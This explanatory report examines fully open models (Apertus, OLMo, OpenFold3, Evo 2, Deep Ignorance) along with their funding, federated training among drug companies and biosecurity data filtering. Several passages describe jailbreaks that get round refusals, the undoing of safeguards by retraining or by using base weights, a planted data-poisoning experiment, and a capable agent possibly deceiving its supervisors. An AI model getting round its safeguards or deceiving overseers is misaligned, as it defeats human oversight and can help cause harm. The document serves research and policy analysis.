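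One stage of Apertus's training is harder to inspect. The developers wrote a charter for how the model should answer on controversial subjects, with 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. They surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and an average of 97% of those who took a side on an article agreed with it. The developers then had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score possible answers against the charter, and trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring ones. Anyone can rerun this step, but nobody outside Alibaba can check what Qwen learned about neutrality from its private training data.

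AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) is an outside evaluation of the public summary of training data for the newer version of Apertus. The summary scored 87 for transparency and 84 for usefulness at document level, but its section on general information scored only 48 for clarity.

### How an outsider can trace or repeat OLMo's training

Ai2 goes further by distributing the training text itself. *Dolma* (2024) describes its first corpus, three trillion tokens of English web pages, scientific papers, code, social media posts and public-domain books, together with the tools that produced it. The corpus has an attribution licence, but this doesn't determine who owns each text in it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adds the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints for models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

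Because the training text is available, researchers can search it for the likely source of an answer. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace finds long word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, and displays the documents that contain them. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but doesn't prove that it did. The search also misses paraphrases. Researchers can also count how often a name appears in the data. Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, used OLMo to study how a name's frequency in the training data makes a model treat equivalent facts differently.

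*Olmo 3* (2025) describes models whose initial training is split into stages, each with its own dataset. The models train on 5.9 trillion tokens of varied text in pretraining, 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and practice tasks in midtraining, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens that include long documents. Ai2 then trains separate branches, including one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. It trains these two on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with rewards. Ai2 offers the materials for each stage for download on its website.

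A researcher who thinks that some practice tasks in midtraining gave the model a bad habit can take the checkpoint from before that stage, remove those tasks and run the stage again. By the 6ND formula, midtraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 10¹¹, or about 1.9×10²² FLOP. At the Apertus team's pace, that is between 11 and 12 days on 64 of the Swiss chips. Repeating pretraining would take around sixty times as long, which is more than most university groups could manage.

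To test their design, the Apertus developers trained models on the exact sequence of tokens that OLMo 2 was trained on in its first 20,000 steps. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached the same error as OLMo 2 with 46% fewer tokens, and their 7-billion-parameter model did so with 30% fewer, though the larger model was unstable early in training. Because Ai2 had published its data in a form that let others train on it in the same order, the comparison avoided the differences in data that usually make two developers' methods hard to compare.

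### The award from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia

The US award is worth $152 million, of which the National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. It supports Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project that runs for five years, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes Nvidia's share as technology, resources and expertise, so it is an in-kind contribution. Ai2 leads the project, with partners at the universities of Washington, New Mexico and New Hampshire and the University of Hawai'i at Hilo.

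NSF wants models that American scientists can adapt to their own fields. In *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models* (Wells), Nvidia presents its part as support for US scientific leadership and the White House's AI plan. The company also has a commercial interest, since every laboratory that adapts an open model needs chips to run it.

The project's computing cluster, which uses Nvidia's B300 systems, started running in May 2026, so Ai2 must have trained OLMo 3, released in 2025, on other machines. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues for sharing by estimating that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, leaving 18% for the final model. The estimate comes from Ai2's internal research and applies only "in some cases". Closed developers keep what they learn from exploratory work to themselves, while Ai2 intends to publish its findings so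 that others needn't repeat the experiments. Sharing can clearly save others work, as when the Apertus team used OLMo 2's data.

### The National AI Research Resource

OMAI concentrates its computing on one developer's models, while the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024, spreads computing and other resources over hundreds of smaller projects. US-based researchers and teachers apply through its website, describing their project and the machine, dataset or model they need. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a post on Granted AI's company blog, explains that decisions follow a monthly cycle and that this is not a grant competition. Successful applicants receive time on a machine or access to a service, but must fund salaries from other sources.

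NSF counts 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental organisations as partners in NAIRR. The agencies provide data and time on public supercomputers. Companies provide cloud computing, software and access to models, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. A researcher who gets free access to a closed model through NAIRR can't see how it works, so the programme widens access to AI without necessarily making it more open.

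The number of projects has grown from 490, in an earlier count by FedScoop, to over 800 in NSF's latest count. Granted AI's figure of about 900 includes educators.

Some research needs data that researchers are not allowed to publish, such as medical records. The pilot set up a separate track for this research, NAIRR Secure, under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. Researchers work inside a protected computing environment, so they can publish findings without releasing the records. NSF's plans for the next phase do not mention the track, so its future is unclear.

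The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September, NSF announced an operations centre that will run NAIRR as a lasting part of its research infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Granted AI, the agreement is worth $35 million over five years. The centre will coordinate the partners, run the website and support users. Its budget of about $7 million a year would not buy many chips, so NAIRR will continue to depend on what agencies and companies offer. No law establishes NAIRR. FedScoop reported that earlier bills to do so had failed to pass, and MeriTalk reported that senators from both parties reintroduced one in 2026.

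### Safety tests and scores

The Apertus developers tested their own models for bias, toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. They also questioned the models manually about weapons, medical disinformation, private individuals and propaganda in languages with few speakers. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release, and they set up a public site where users can report further problems.

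They ran many of the same automated tests on other open models, including OLMo 2. The table below shows their results for the versions trained to follow instructions. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, including ones phrased to get round its refusals, so a lower score is better.

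| Model | Training data published | MMLU | GPQA | Competition maths | HarmBench (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 69.6 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 77.9 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | No | 87.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | No | 86.6 | 46.9 | 67.8 | 10.6 |

Qwen had the best safety score and Llama the worst, so openness doesn't predict the score. On harmful requests made without any trick, Apertus scored 10.3 and OLMo 2 scored 9.7, both better than Llama or Qwen. Apertus is weak against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Its developers decided not to work on these, arguing that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, and that whoever offers Apertus as a service should add their own safeguards. Ordinary users therefore depend on their provider's safeguards,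 and Blick's *Apertus 2.0* counts more than ten providers.

The developers worried that a model trained on so many languages might refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in another language. On a test in 12 languages, the 70-billion-parameter model's score for requests involving crime was 39 in English and between 38 and 44 in the others, including Bengali. This offers some reassurance that the model is about equally safe or unsafe in these languages, but the developers had trained it to converse in 149.

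Apertus covers many languages, but its strengths in 2025 were narrower. It translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, better than Llama 3.3 did. But on questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages, it scored 58, compared with 72 for Llama and 70 for Qwen.

*Apertus* compares its models only with other open models. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can process images and audio and can reason before answering. But Ibrahim (2026) found in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for the model to compete.

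OLMo has come closer to matching the closed models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes its models as competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models. The later OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI, but the leading companies have since released much stronger models.

### Does full publication help safety research?

Researchers studying a closed model can usually only prompt the finished version. With a fully open model, they can also search the training data, find the checkpoint at which a behaviour appeared, and change one stage of training to see whether the behaviour goes away.

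The Apertus team built an experiment of this kind into its main training run. It added a small set of artificial examples for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change how a model behaves. The team published the examples, so others can now study how planted text affects a 70-billion-parameter model. A company is unlikely to add such examples to its own product for the benefit of outside researchers.

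How far such results apply to leading models depends on the subject. Findings about memorisation or poisoning have a fair chance of applying, because larger models learn from text in much the same way. Apertus 1.0 gets less than a third of GPQA questions right, so it's harder to use it to study how a capable AI agent might deceive its supervisors over a long task. OLMo 3.1 is better suited to research on reasoning. Full publication therefore helps safety research most on questions about how training shapes a model, and least on dangers that appear only in the strongest systems.

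The main objection is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can switch the model off, but Ai2 and the Swiss universities cannot. Safety training doesn't solve this. *Apertus* concedes that further training can undo any safeguards, and a malicious user can avoid them without retraining by using the base model, which the team also published, from before the safety training.

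The developers responded by filtering personal details, toxic language and websites that had opted out from the data before training, so that this material never entered the model. The filters were not designed to remove knowledge of how to make weapons, which other projects have tried to do.

A stronger defence of the release is that it gave attackers little they didn't already have. When Apertus came out, anyone could download Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, and both beat it at science, maths and programming in the Swiss team's own tests, so someone planning a cyberattack would have had no reason to choose Apertus. The defence is weaker for propaganda in small languages, where Apertus may be the best free option. Its developers named this as a new risk and tested for it by hand.

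The same defence may not hold for later models. Blick reports that Apertus 2.0, which is already in training and due in 2027, concentrates on programming, maths and multi-step tasks, all of which have obvious uses for attackers. Its developers will have to compare it with whatever is freely available then. Developers may also find it hard to withhold a model after promising to release it. NSF and Nvidia announced in 2025 that OMAI would produce fully open models, years before anyone could test the last of them. If one proved dangerous, Ai2 would have to disappoint its funders to withhold it.

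For Apertus 1.0 and OLMo 2, the balance clearly favours publication.

### What donated chips commit a programme to

Nvidia's contribution to OMAI is technology, so Ai2 can't spend it on a competitor's chips or on more researchers. The stated $77 million may also overstate the cost to Nvidia, if Nvidia values the equipment at the price customers pay. Ai2 benefits either way, but each year its engineers spend adapting software to Nvidia's systems makes switching suppliers later more expensive.

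Buying the machine doesn't remove this dependence. Alps runs on Nvidia chips too, and the Apertus team built its training code on Nvidia's software. When a fault in the chips' driver made the machine's performance erratic, the engineers had to switch off the feature responsible. They also worked around a memory problem that only a driver update could fully fix.

Ownership of the computers matters more when a partner wants to leave. CSCS can give computing time on Alps to other scientists, but no company can take the machine back. OMAI needs Nvidia to keep supporting its equipment, NSF to keep funding it through several federal budgets, and Cirrascale, the cloud company that manages the cluster, to stay in business. NAIRR is more exposed, because its company partners can decline to renew their offers and no law obliges the government to replace what they provided.

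A cluster that stays the same size could also fall far behind over five years. If the compute behind leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, the gap would grow by a factor of 25 in two years. Unless the partners add enough hardware during the project to keep pace, its later models would be further from the frontier than its early ones.

Schlag argues that Switzerland needs its own model because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. The argument also applies to the chips in the next Swiss supercomputer if an American company supplies them. A model that people have already downloaded is safer from such decisions. Swissinfo reports at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus and more than a hundred derived versions, including one for South-East Asian languages. Users could keep running these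 even if the Swiss programme lost its computer.

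## OpenFold3: training on drug companies' data that stays private

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that also belongs to Alphabet, published AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* in May 2024. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with other molecules attached to it, such as DNA, RNA or a drug. Researchers could use it on a web server for non-commercial work, but unlike Apertus, it could not be downloaded at the time because its developers had released neither the code nor the weights.

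A protein's shape largely determines what it does. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, so a chemist who can predict the fit has fewer compounds to make and test. Finding a structure by experiment is expensive. Researchers usually have to crystallise the protein and analyse how X-rays scatter off it, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

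### The protest over AlphaFold 3

DeepMind had published the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* that within an hour of AlphaFold 3's publication, scientists were emailing one another to ask how the developers could make claims that nobody else could test or reproduce. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter that she and others wrote to *Nature*.

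In their letter, the critics complained about the lack of "code, or even executables", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). An executable is a program that people can run without seeing its source code. With one, the critics could have tested AlphaFold 3 on structures they chose, including proteins unlike any in its training data. They would still have needed the code to learn which parts of its design made it more accurate.

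Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from its paper was also difficult because the paper left out some details. The team behind OpenFold3, an open copy of the model, did its best to replicate it, but Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that some differences remain.

A critic writing in Undark blamed the journal as well. The critic argued that AlphaFold 3 should have appeared only as a preprint until everything needed to reproduce the results was available, or even as a blog post, which is how OpenAI announced its video generator Sora. On this view, a company may keep its software secret, but a journal shouldn't then publish the results as science that others can build on.

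DeepMind limited access to AlphaFold 3 to a web server because it considered this the right balance between researchers' access and its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs, and competitors with the weights could have done the same. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that the code was missing because of worries about biological misuse, but Undark's critic notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave this as a reason for limiting access.

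DeepMind soon promised to release AlphaFold 3 within six months, and published the code for non-commercial use on 11 November 2024. Researchers who wanted the weights had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). At that point, only scientists with an academic affiliation qualified. Access to the weights is still at DeepMind's "sole discretion", Understanding AI reports.

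These terms fit the commercial explanation better than the biosecurity one, because they exclude drug companies that want to design medicines but let academics apply for the weights. The approval step might also screen out dangerous applicants, so the terms don't rule out that DeepMind was concerned about biosecurity too.

### Why drug companies paid for an open copy

In 2018, when the first AlphaFold won a prediction contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, described a fear he shared with other academics that industrial laboratories would do the best research and leave them "mere breadcrumbs". In 2021 he co-founded OpenFold to reproduce AlphaFold's advances openly, and he now runs a laboratory at Columbia University. His group developed OpenFold3 with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and Seoul National University, according to SynBioBeta's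 *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3*.

The project needed computing worth millions of dollars, so its founders asked the pharmaceutical industry for help. Drug companies did not want to depend on Google for the technology, particularly since Isomorphic competes with them. In return for their support, member companies have a say in the research priorities and can use new models before OpenFold releases them to everyone. The *OF3p2 technical report*, on the second preview of OpenFold3, lists the drug maker Novo Nordisk, Amazon's cloud division AWS and the chip makers AMD and Nvidia among the contributing institutions.

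The OpenFold Consortium released its first preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025. According to the consortium, the developers trained it on more than 300,000 public, experimentally determined structures and a collection of synthetic ones. In March 2026 the consortium published a second preview with its training datasets, weights, evaluation scripts, and code for training and running the model. OpenFold3 therefore meets the definition of a fully open model. Its Apache 2.0 licence also allows commercial use, which DeepMind's terms forbid. People who download *OpenFold3-preview* are asked for their name, employer and intended use, but they get access automatically.

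### How close the copy is

The consortium aims for a "bitwise" reproduction of AlphaFold 3, meaning one that matches it exactly, but hasn't achieved this yet. The technical report places the second preview near AlphaFold 3's level, and the OpenFold Consortium calls it competitive on most of the kinds of structure it tested. Neurosnap's *OpenFold3* reports that AlphaFold 3 is ahead overall on complexes of several proteins, with its largest lead on antibodies bound to their targets. These are commercially important because many best-selling medicines are antibodies.

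AlphaFold 3 also does best on Runs N' Poses, a test of how well a model places small, drug-like molecules in a protein. Its advantage is clearest when the binding pocket is unlike those in the training data. OpenFold3 does worse partly because it often generates a good position for the molecule but doesn't rank it first among its candidates. A chemist with a new compound can't know which candidate is right, so the score for the top-ranked candidate is a better guide to the model's usefulness than the score for the best one.

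Still, anyone can now download a model close to AlphaFold 3, and the first preview of it appeared only 17 months after the *Nature* paper. Boltz-1, another open model of this type, also has public code and weights. DeepMind published its method but withheld the weights, which gave it a lead over its competitors but did not stop them from catching up. Any protection against misuse that the restrictions offered would also be temporary.

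Isomorphic's newer system, IsoDDE, could be harder to copy. OpenFold had a paper to work from when it rebuilt AlphaFold 3, but it has much less to go on if a company keeps the design secret. AlQuraishi had to judge IsoDDE's design from its results. He told Scientific American that those on molecules very different from its training data suggest the company "must've done something pretty novel".

### The structures that companies keep to themselves

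OpenFold3 and its rivals also lack data. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Drug companies have determined many more in their own projects but keep them confidential, because a structure can show competitors which protein a company is working on and what kind of molecule it is trying. John Karanicolas of the drug company AbbVie told *Nature* that the data missing from the public archive "is exactly the data that's present in our internal data", as excerpted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*.

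Apheris, a Berlin company whose software trains models across several organisations, runs a network that lets drug companies use these structures jointly. Apheris (2025) announced its first project, with AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, in March of that year. Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October (Apheris, *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). AlQuraishi's laboratory worked with them to adapt OpenFold3. The five companies contributed 20,167 structures, several thousand each, which roughly tripled the drug-related data available for training. The whole network now has nine member companies.

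### Federated averaging step by step

The companies used federated learning, in which each owner trains a copy of the same model on its own computers and an operator combines the copies. A standard way to combine them is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2016. One round works like this:

1. The operator sends every firm the current shared parameters.
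2. Each firm trains its copy on its own structures for an agreed number of steps, which changes the parameters.
3. Each firm sends back its new parameters and keeps its structures.
4. The operator averages the parameters, and the firms start the next round from the result.

The average gives more weight to firms with more data:

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

For each parameter, w is the new shared value and wₖ is the value firm k returns. Firm k has nₖ training structures, and n is the total for all firms.

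Suppose one firm has 6,000 structures and returns 0.40 for some parameter, while another has 2,000 and returns 0.80. The first firm has three quarters of the 8,000 structures, so its value gets a weight of 0.75 and the second firm's gets 0.25. The new shared value is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50. The operator repeats this for every parameter.

If the two firms counted equally, the value would be 0.60, and each of the smaller firm's structures would have three times as much influence as each of the larger firm's. The partners therefore have to agree on the weights as well as the software. Apheris says in *A new operational standard for industrial federation* that it had all five firms train in step mainly so that they would contribute equally.

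When each firm takes a single, basic training step per round, averaging gives the same result as pooling the data. Each firm starts from the shared value w₀ and returns w₀ − ηgₖ, where η is the learning rate and gₖ is the slope of the error, averaged over the firm's structures. The weighted average is then w₀ − ηΣₖ(nₖ/n)gₖ, and the sum is the average slope over all the structures. If the firms take many steps before averaging, each copy drifts towards what suits its owner's data, and the average can be worse than a model trained on the pooled data. Averaging after every step avoids this drift but requires sending the whole model back and forth each time.

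NVIDIA's *Training Federated AI Models to Predict Protein Properties* shows the benefit on a smaller problem, predicting where in a cell a protein is found. Models that each site trained alone averaged 78.8% accuracy, and federated averaging raised this to 81.7%. On OpenFold3 and Boltz-1, Apheris tried both federated averaging and DiLoCo, a newer method that lets sites exchange updates less often.

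### Five companies training in step

In the full run, the firms combined their models every ten steps, and each sent about 2 gigabytes per round. Each firm used 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, rented from AWS, for close to a month. In total, they used just under 60,000 chip-hours. BLOOM took more than a million chip-hours on older chips, but its engineers were training a much larger model from scratch.

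Every round had to wait for the slowest firm. Apheris gives the example of a firm that takes 24 seconds longer per round than the others, which would delay everyone by more than three hours over 500 rounds. If one firm's system stopped, all five had to pause. The firms therefore reserved their chips for the same month. None could join a training cycle until its own security staff had approved the software.

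The firms also had to standardise their structures, which they had prepared in different ways. Nobody could compare the files side by side, so the firms agreed on a common format and quality standard, and each checked its own files against it. They also agreed on a way to choose test structures without seeing one another's data, so that a structure one firm trained on would not end up in another firm's test.

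During preparation, Apheris' engineers found that the software combining the models used more memory with each round and eventually crashed. Apheris contributed its fix to NVIDIA FLARE, the open-source software that its own product is built on, so hospitals or universities that use FLARE can benefit too.

### What an update can give away

A firm that keeps its structures on its own computers still sends out some information about them, because the model update it shares depends on the data. In the simplest case, where a linear model is trained on one example to reduce its squared error, the update is the example's input multiplied by a number. Anyone who sees the update can work out the input except for its scale.

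OpenFold3 is far more complicated, and each update in this project combined the effects of 80 batches of structures, so recovering a single structure would be much harder. A less ambitious attacker could look for a protein that one firm's update made the model unusually good at. That would hint that the firm was working on the protein, which a competitor might pay well to know.

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the operator. The two firms above, whose weighted contributions were 0.30 and 0.20, could privately agree on a random number, say 7.13. One firm adds it and sends 7.43, and the other subtracts it and sends −6.93. The operator learns little from either number alone, but they add up to 0.50, the correct average. Real systems choose the random numbers so that the operator learns nothing from a single masked value.

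With only two firms, this doesn't protect them from each other. The first firm knows it contributed 0.30, so it can subtract that from 0.50 and divide the remaining 0.20 by the second firm's weight of 0.25 to get 0.80, the value the second firm wanted to hide. With five firms, each can work out only the combined contribution of the other four, unless some of them share what they know.

Secure aggregation also does not stop the finished model from revealing training structures it may have memorised. The firms need rules about who can use the model and what anyone can run on their data. In Apheris' network, each company decides which computations to allow on its structures. The software inside a company can send data to the operator, but nobody outside can open a connection into the company. Apheris also says it attacks finished models to check that they do not leak training data.

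That assurance comes from Apheris, which sells the system. Apheris calls its method of combining the updates "privacy-preserving" but does not name the technique, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the protection was. The five drug companies know more, and their security departments' approval of the software is better evidence than Apheris's description.

### Who gets the improved model

The five firms tested the resulting model on 1,056 private structures that they had kept out of training. The share of predictions that reproduced the contact between protein and drug with high accuracy (a score of at least 0.8 out of 1) rose from 35.6% for the public OpenFold3 to 52.1% for the federated version, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*. The share that placed the drug molecule correctly, typically within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of its measured position, rose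 from 28.9% to 46.8%.

The model beat every public model that the firms tested. Inc. Russia reports about 40% on the first measure for Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. The new model also beat the versions that each firm had trained on its own data alone, which is the best evidence that the collaboration was worthwhile. But it still put the drug in the wrong place more than half the time. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data, so the results are a good guide to the model's value for those companies but probably overstate its value for a university laboratory working on a disease that none of them has studied.

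Such a laboratory can't use the model anyway. Under the network's contracts, the weights belong to the companies that took part, and a member that stays out of a project does not receive its model. *Nature* reported in 2025 that there were no plans to offer the model outside the network. The Apache licence permits this because it lets companies keep their improvements to open software private. The same will apply to AISB Bind, a follow-on project that AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson began in September 2026. The four companies are training a model to predict how tightly a drug binds to its target, and each will receive a copy in early 2027, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*.

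### Published scores that outsiders can't check

Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold Consortium's executive committee, told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that the federated model's performance would be public, and the companies have since published the scores. These show how the same basic model performed before and after training on more data, and they suggest that a shortage of drug-related structures limited the public models. That is a good argument for governments and charities to pay for more of these structures.

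The partners have shared the benefits of their data with one another, but outsiders have no way to check the reported scores. Inc. Russia notes that the work has not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers can't freely test the model. Wankowicz's objection to AlphaFold 3 therefore applies even more strongly here, because scientists could at least try AlphaFold 3 on a web server.

The companies have a commercial reason to keep the weights private, since they paid for them and contributed the data. Apheris claims that its models don't leak data, so it would be hard for the companies to argue that publishing the weights would expose their structures. If that claim is wrong, each company has already exposed its structures to four competitors.

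In August 2026 OpenBind, another drug-discovery project, released a fully open model, OpenBind-0, with 717 new structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Anyone can run the model on those structures and compare its predictions with the measurements. The drug companies could also run their model on all 717 structures and publish every prediction. Outsiders could then check its accuracy without seeing the weights or any company's private structures.

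## Evo 2 and Deep Ignorance: open models with dangerous data left out

The five drug companies trained their version of OpenFold3 on private structures and kept the weights. The developers of Evo 2 and Deep Ignorance published theirs, but before training they removed data that might help someone build a biological weapon. Both teams gave biosecurity as their reason for filtering, whereas outsiders had to guess whether it played any part in DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3.

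### What Evo 2 predicts

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. During training, Evo 2 predicts each nucleotide from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Researchers can use these predictions to judge mutations by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the normal version of a gene and to a version with one letter changed. A change that makes the sequence much less probable has probably been rare in evolution, often because it does damage. Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The model can also write new DNA sequences.

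The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, built Evo 2 with researchers and engineers from Nvidia and scientists from Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, spent part of a sabbatical on the design, which lets the model read up to a million nucleotides at once. Training took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in a cloud service that Nvidia runs on Amazon's machines.

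NVIDIA lists two sizes of Evo 2, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Its training data consist of 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and humans. By the 6ND formula, training the larger version took about 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP, around a third of what Apertus 70B needed. This estimate is rough because Evo 2's design differs from that of an ordinary language model.

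The partners published the weights, the training data, and the code for training and running the model, so Evo 2 is fully open. Nvidia also offers it through BioNeMo, its platform for biology software (Costa, *Massive Foundation Model for Biomolecular Sciences Now Available via NVIDIA BioNeMo*). Nvidia has the same commercial interest here as in OMAI.

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper in March 2026 (AZoLifeSciences, *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life*, 2026). By then, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face and the training data more than 48,000 times (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026).

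### The viruses the team left out

Arc's 2025 announcement says that the team excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms". NVIDIA's table is more specific and lists only viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. The team wanted to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (quoted in Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *Experts warn open access bio-data could help AI design dangerous pathogens*). Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her laboratory advised on the release.

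Bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, stayed in the data. Excluding all viruses would have ruled out later work by researchers at Arc and Stanford, who used Evo models to design new bacteriophages in the hope of eventually treating infections that resist antibiotics. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, cautions that the new viruses remain closely related to a natural one, according to Gulf News' *Scientists use AI to design living viruses for the first time*.

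Leaving out the other viruses also makes Evo 2, by design, a poor tool for some medical research. Gene therapies use modified viruses to carry healthy genes into patients' cells, and some vaccines rely on them too. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) similarly notes that, in AI generally, the most competitive systems start from models trained on enormous volumes of general data.

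Arc Institute reports that excluding the dangerous data weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. Testers who tried to make the model produce proteins from dangerous viruses got sequences that were "effectively random". This is good evidence about the model as released, but such a test depends on how hard the testers try, and the developers were reporting on their own model.

The result is weaker evidence of what others could do with the weights. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that later training restored some of the ability lost by excluding the data. Arc expects to need further safety work as biological models become more capable.

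To measure the effect of the exclusion cleanly, the team would have needed to train a second Evo 2 with the viruses left in the data, which would have created the model it was trying to avoid. Researchers can get round this problem by studying a smaller model and knowledge that is less dangerous.

### Deep Ignorance: the same model with and without filtering

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models that differed only in their training data. EleutherAI had started as a group of volunteers but was by then an established research group, and its staff led the filtering and training. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, led the attempts to break the safeguards and ran these attacks on Isambard, a British public supercomputer. Some co-authors also belonged to a group at Oxford. The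 cloud company CoreWeave donated chips for developing the filters.

The filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms that are common in papers on dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve both medicine and weapons. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 91.6% of the main training data. A small classifier then identifies which of the remaining documents are about the unwanted topics. Without the classifier, the filter would also delete many harmless documents that use the same vocabulary.

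The team tried two versions of this and compared them with a model trained on everything:

| Model | Removed from main training data | Removed from final training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none |
| Weak filter | 8.42% of documents | 4.96% of documents |
| Strong filter | 8.42% of documents | 9.36% of documents |

The strong filter skips the classifier entirely, and the weak filter uses it only in the final stage. Both therefore removed more text than a careful filter would have, which Deep Ignorance describes as preferable to removing too little.

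Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained twice on a small part of their remaining text to reach that total. Since the amount of training was the same, any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the missing documents.

### What filtering cost

Running the classifier took about 0.83% as many operations as training a model. The whole filtering run took around a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. At the pace the Apertus team achieved, training one of these models would take about 20,000 chip-hours, so filtering used roughly a seventh as much chip time as training. This share is probably so much higher than 0.83% because the chips sit idle while the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A better-organised run could avoid most of that idle time.

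Filtering also takes a smaller share of compute as models grow, because the compute it needs depends on the amount of text, while training compute depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the classifier's share would fall below 0.1%.

Deep Ignorance found no loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The paper warns, however, that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Doctors and biologists would be most likely to notice, since the deleted documents come disproportionately from their fields.

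### Did the models stay ignorant?

O'Brien and colleagues measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts wrote as a stand-in for dangerous information. With four options per question, guessing should score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, which makes the original test a bad measure of knowledge. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

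The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method of further training that scrambles how a finished model processes harmful text.

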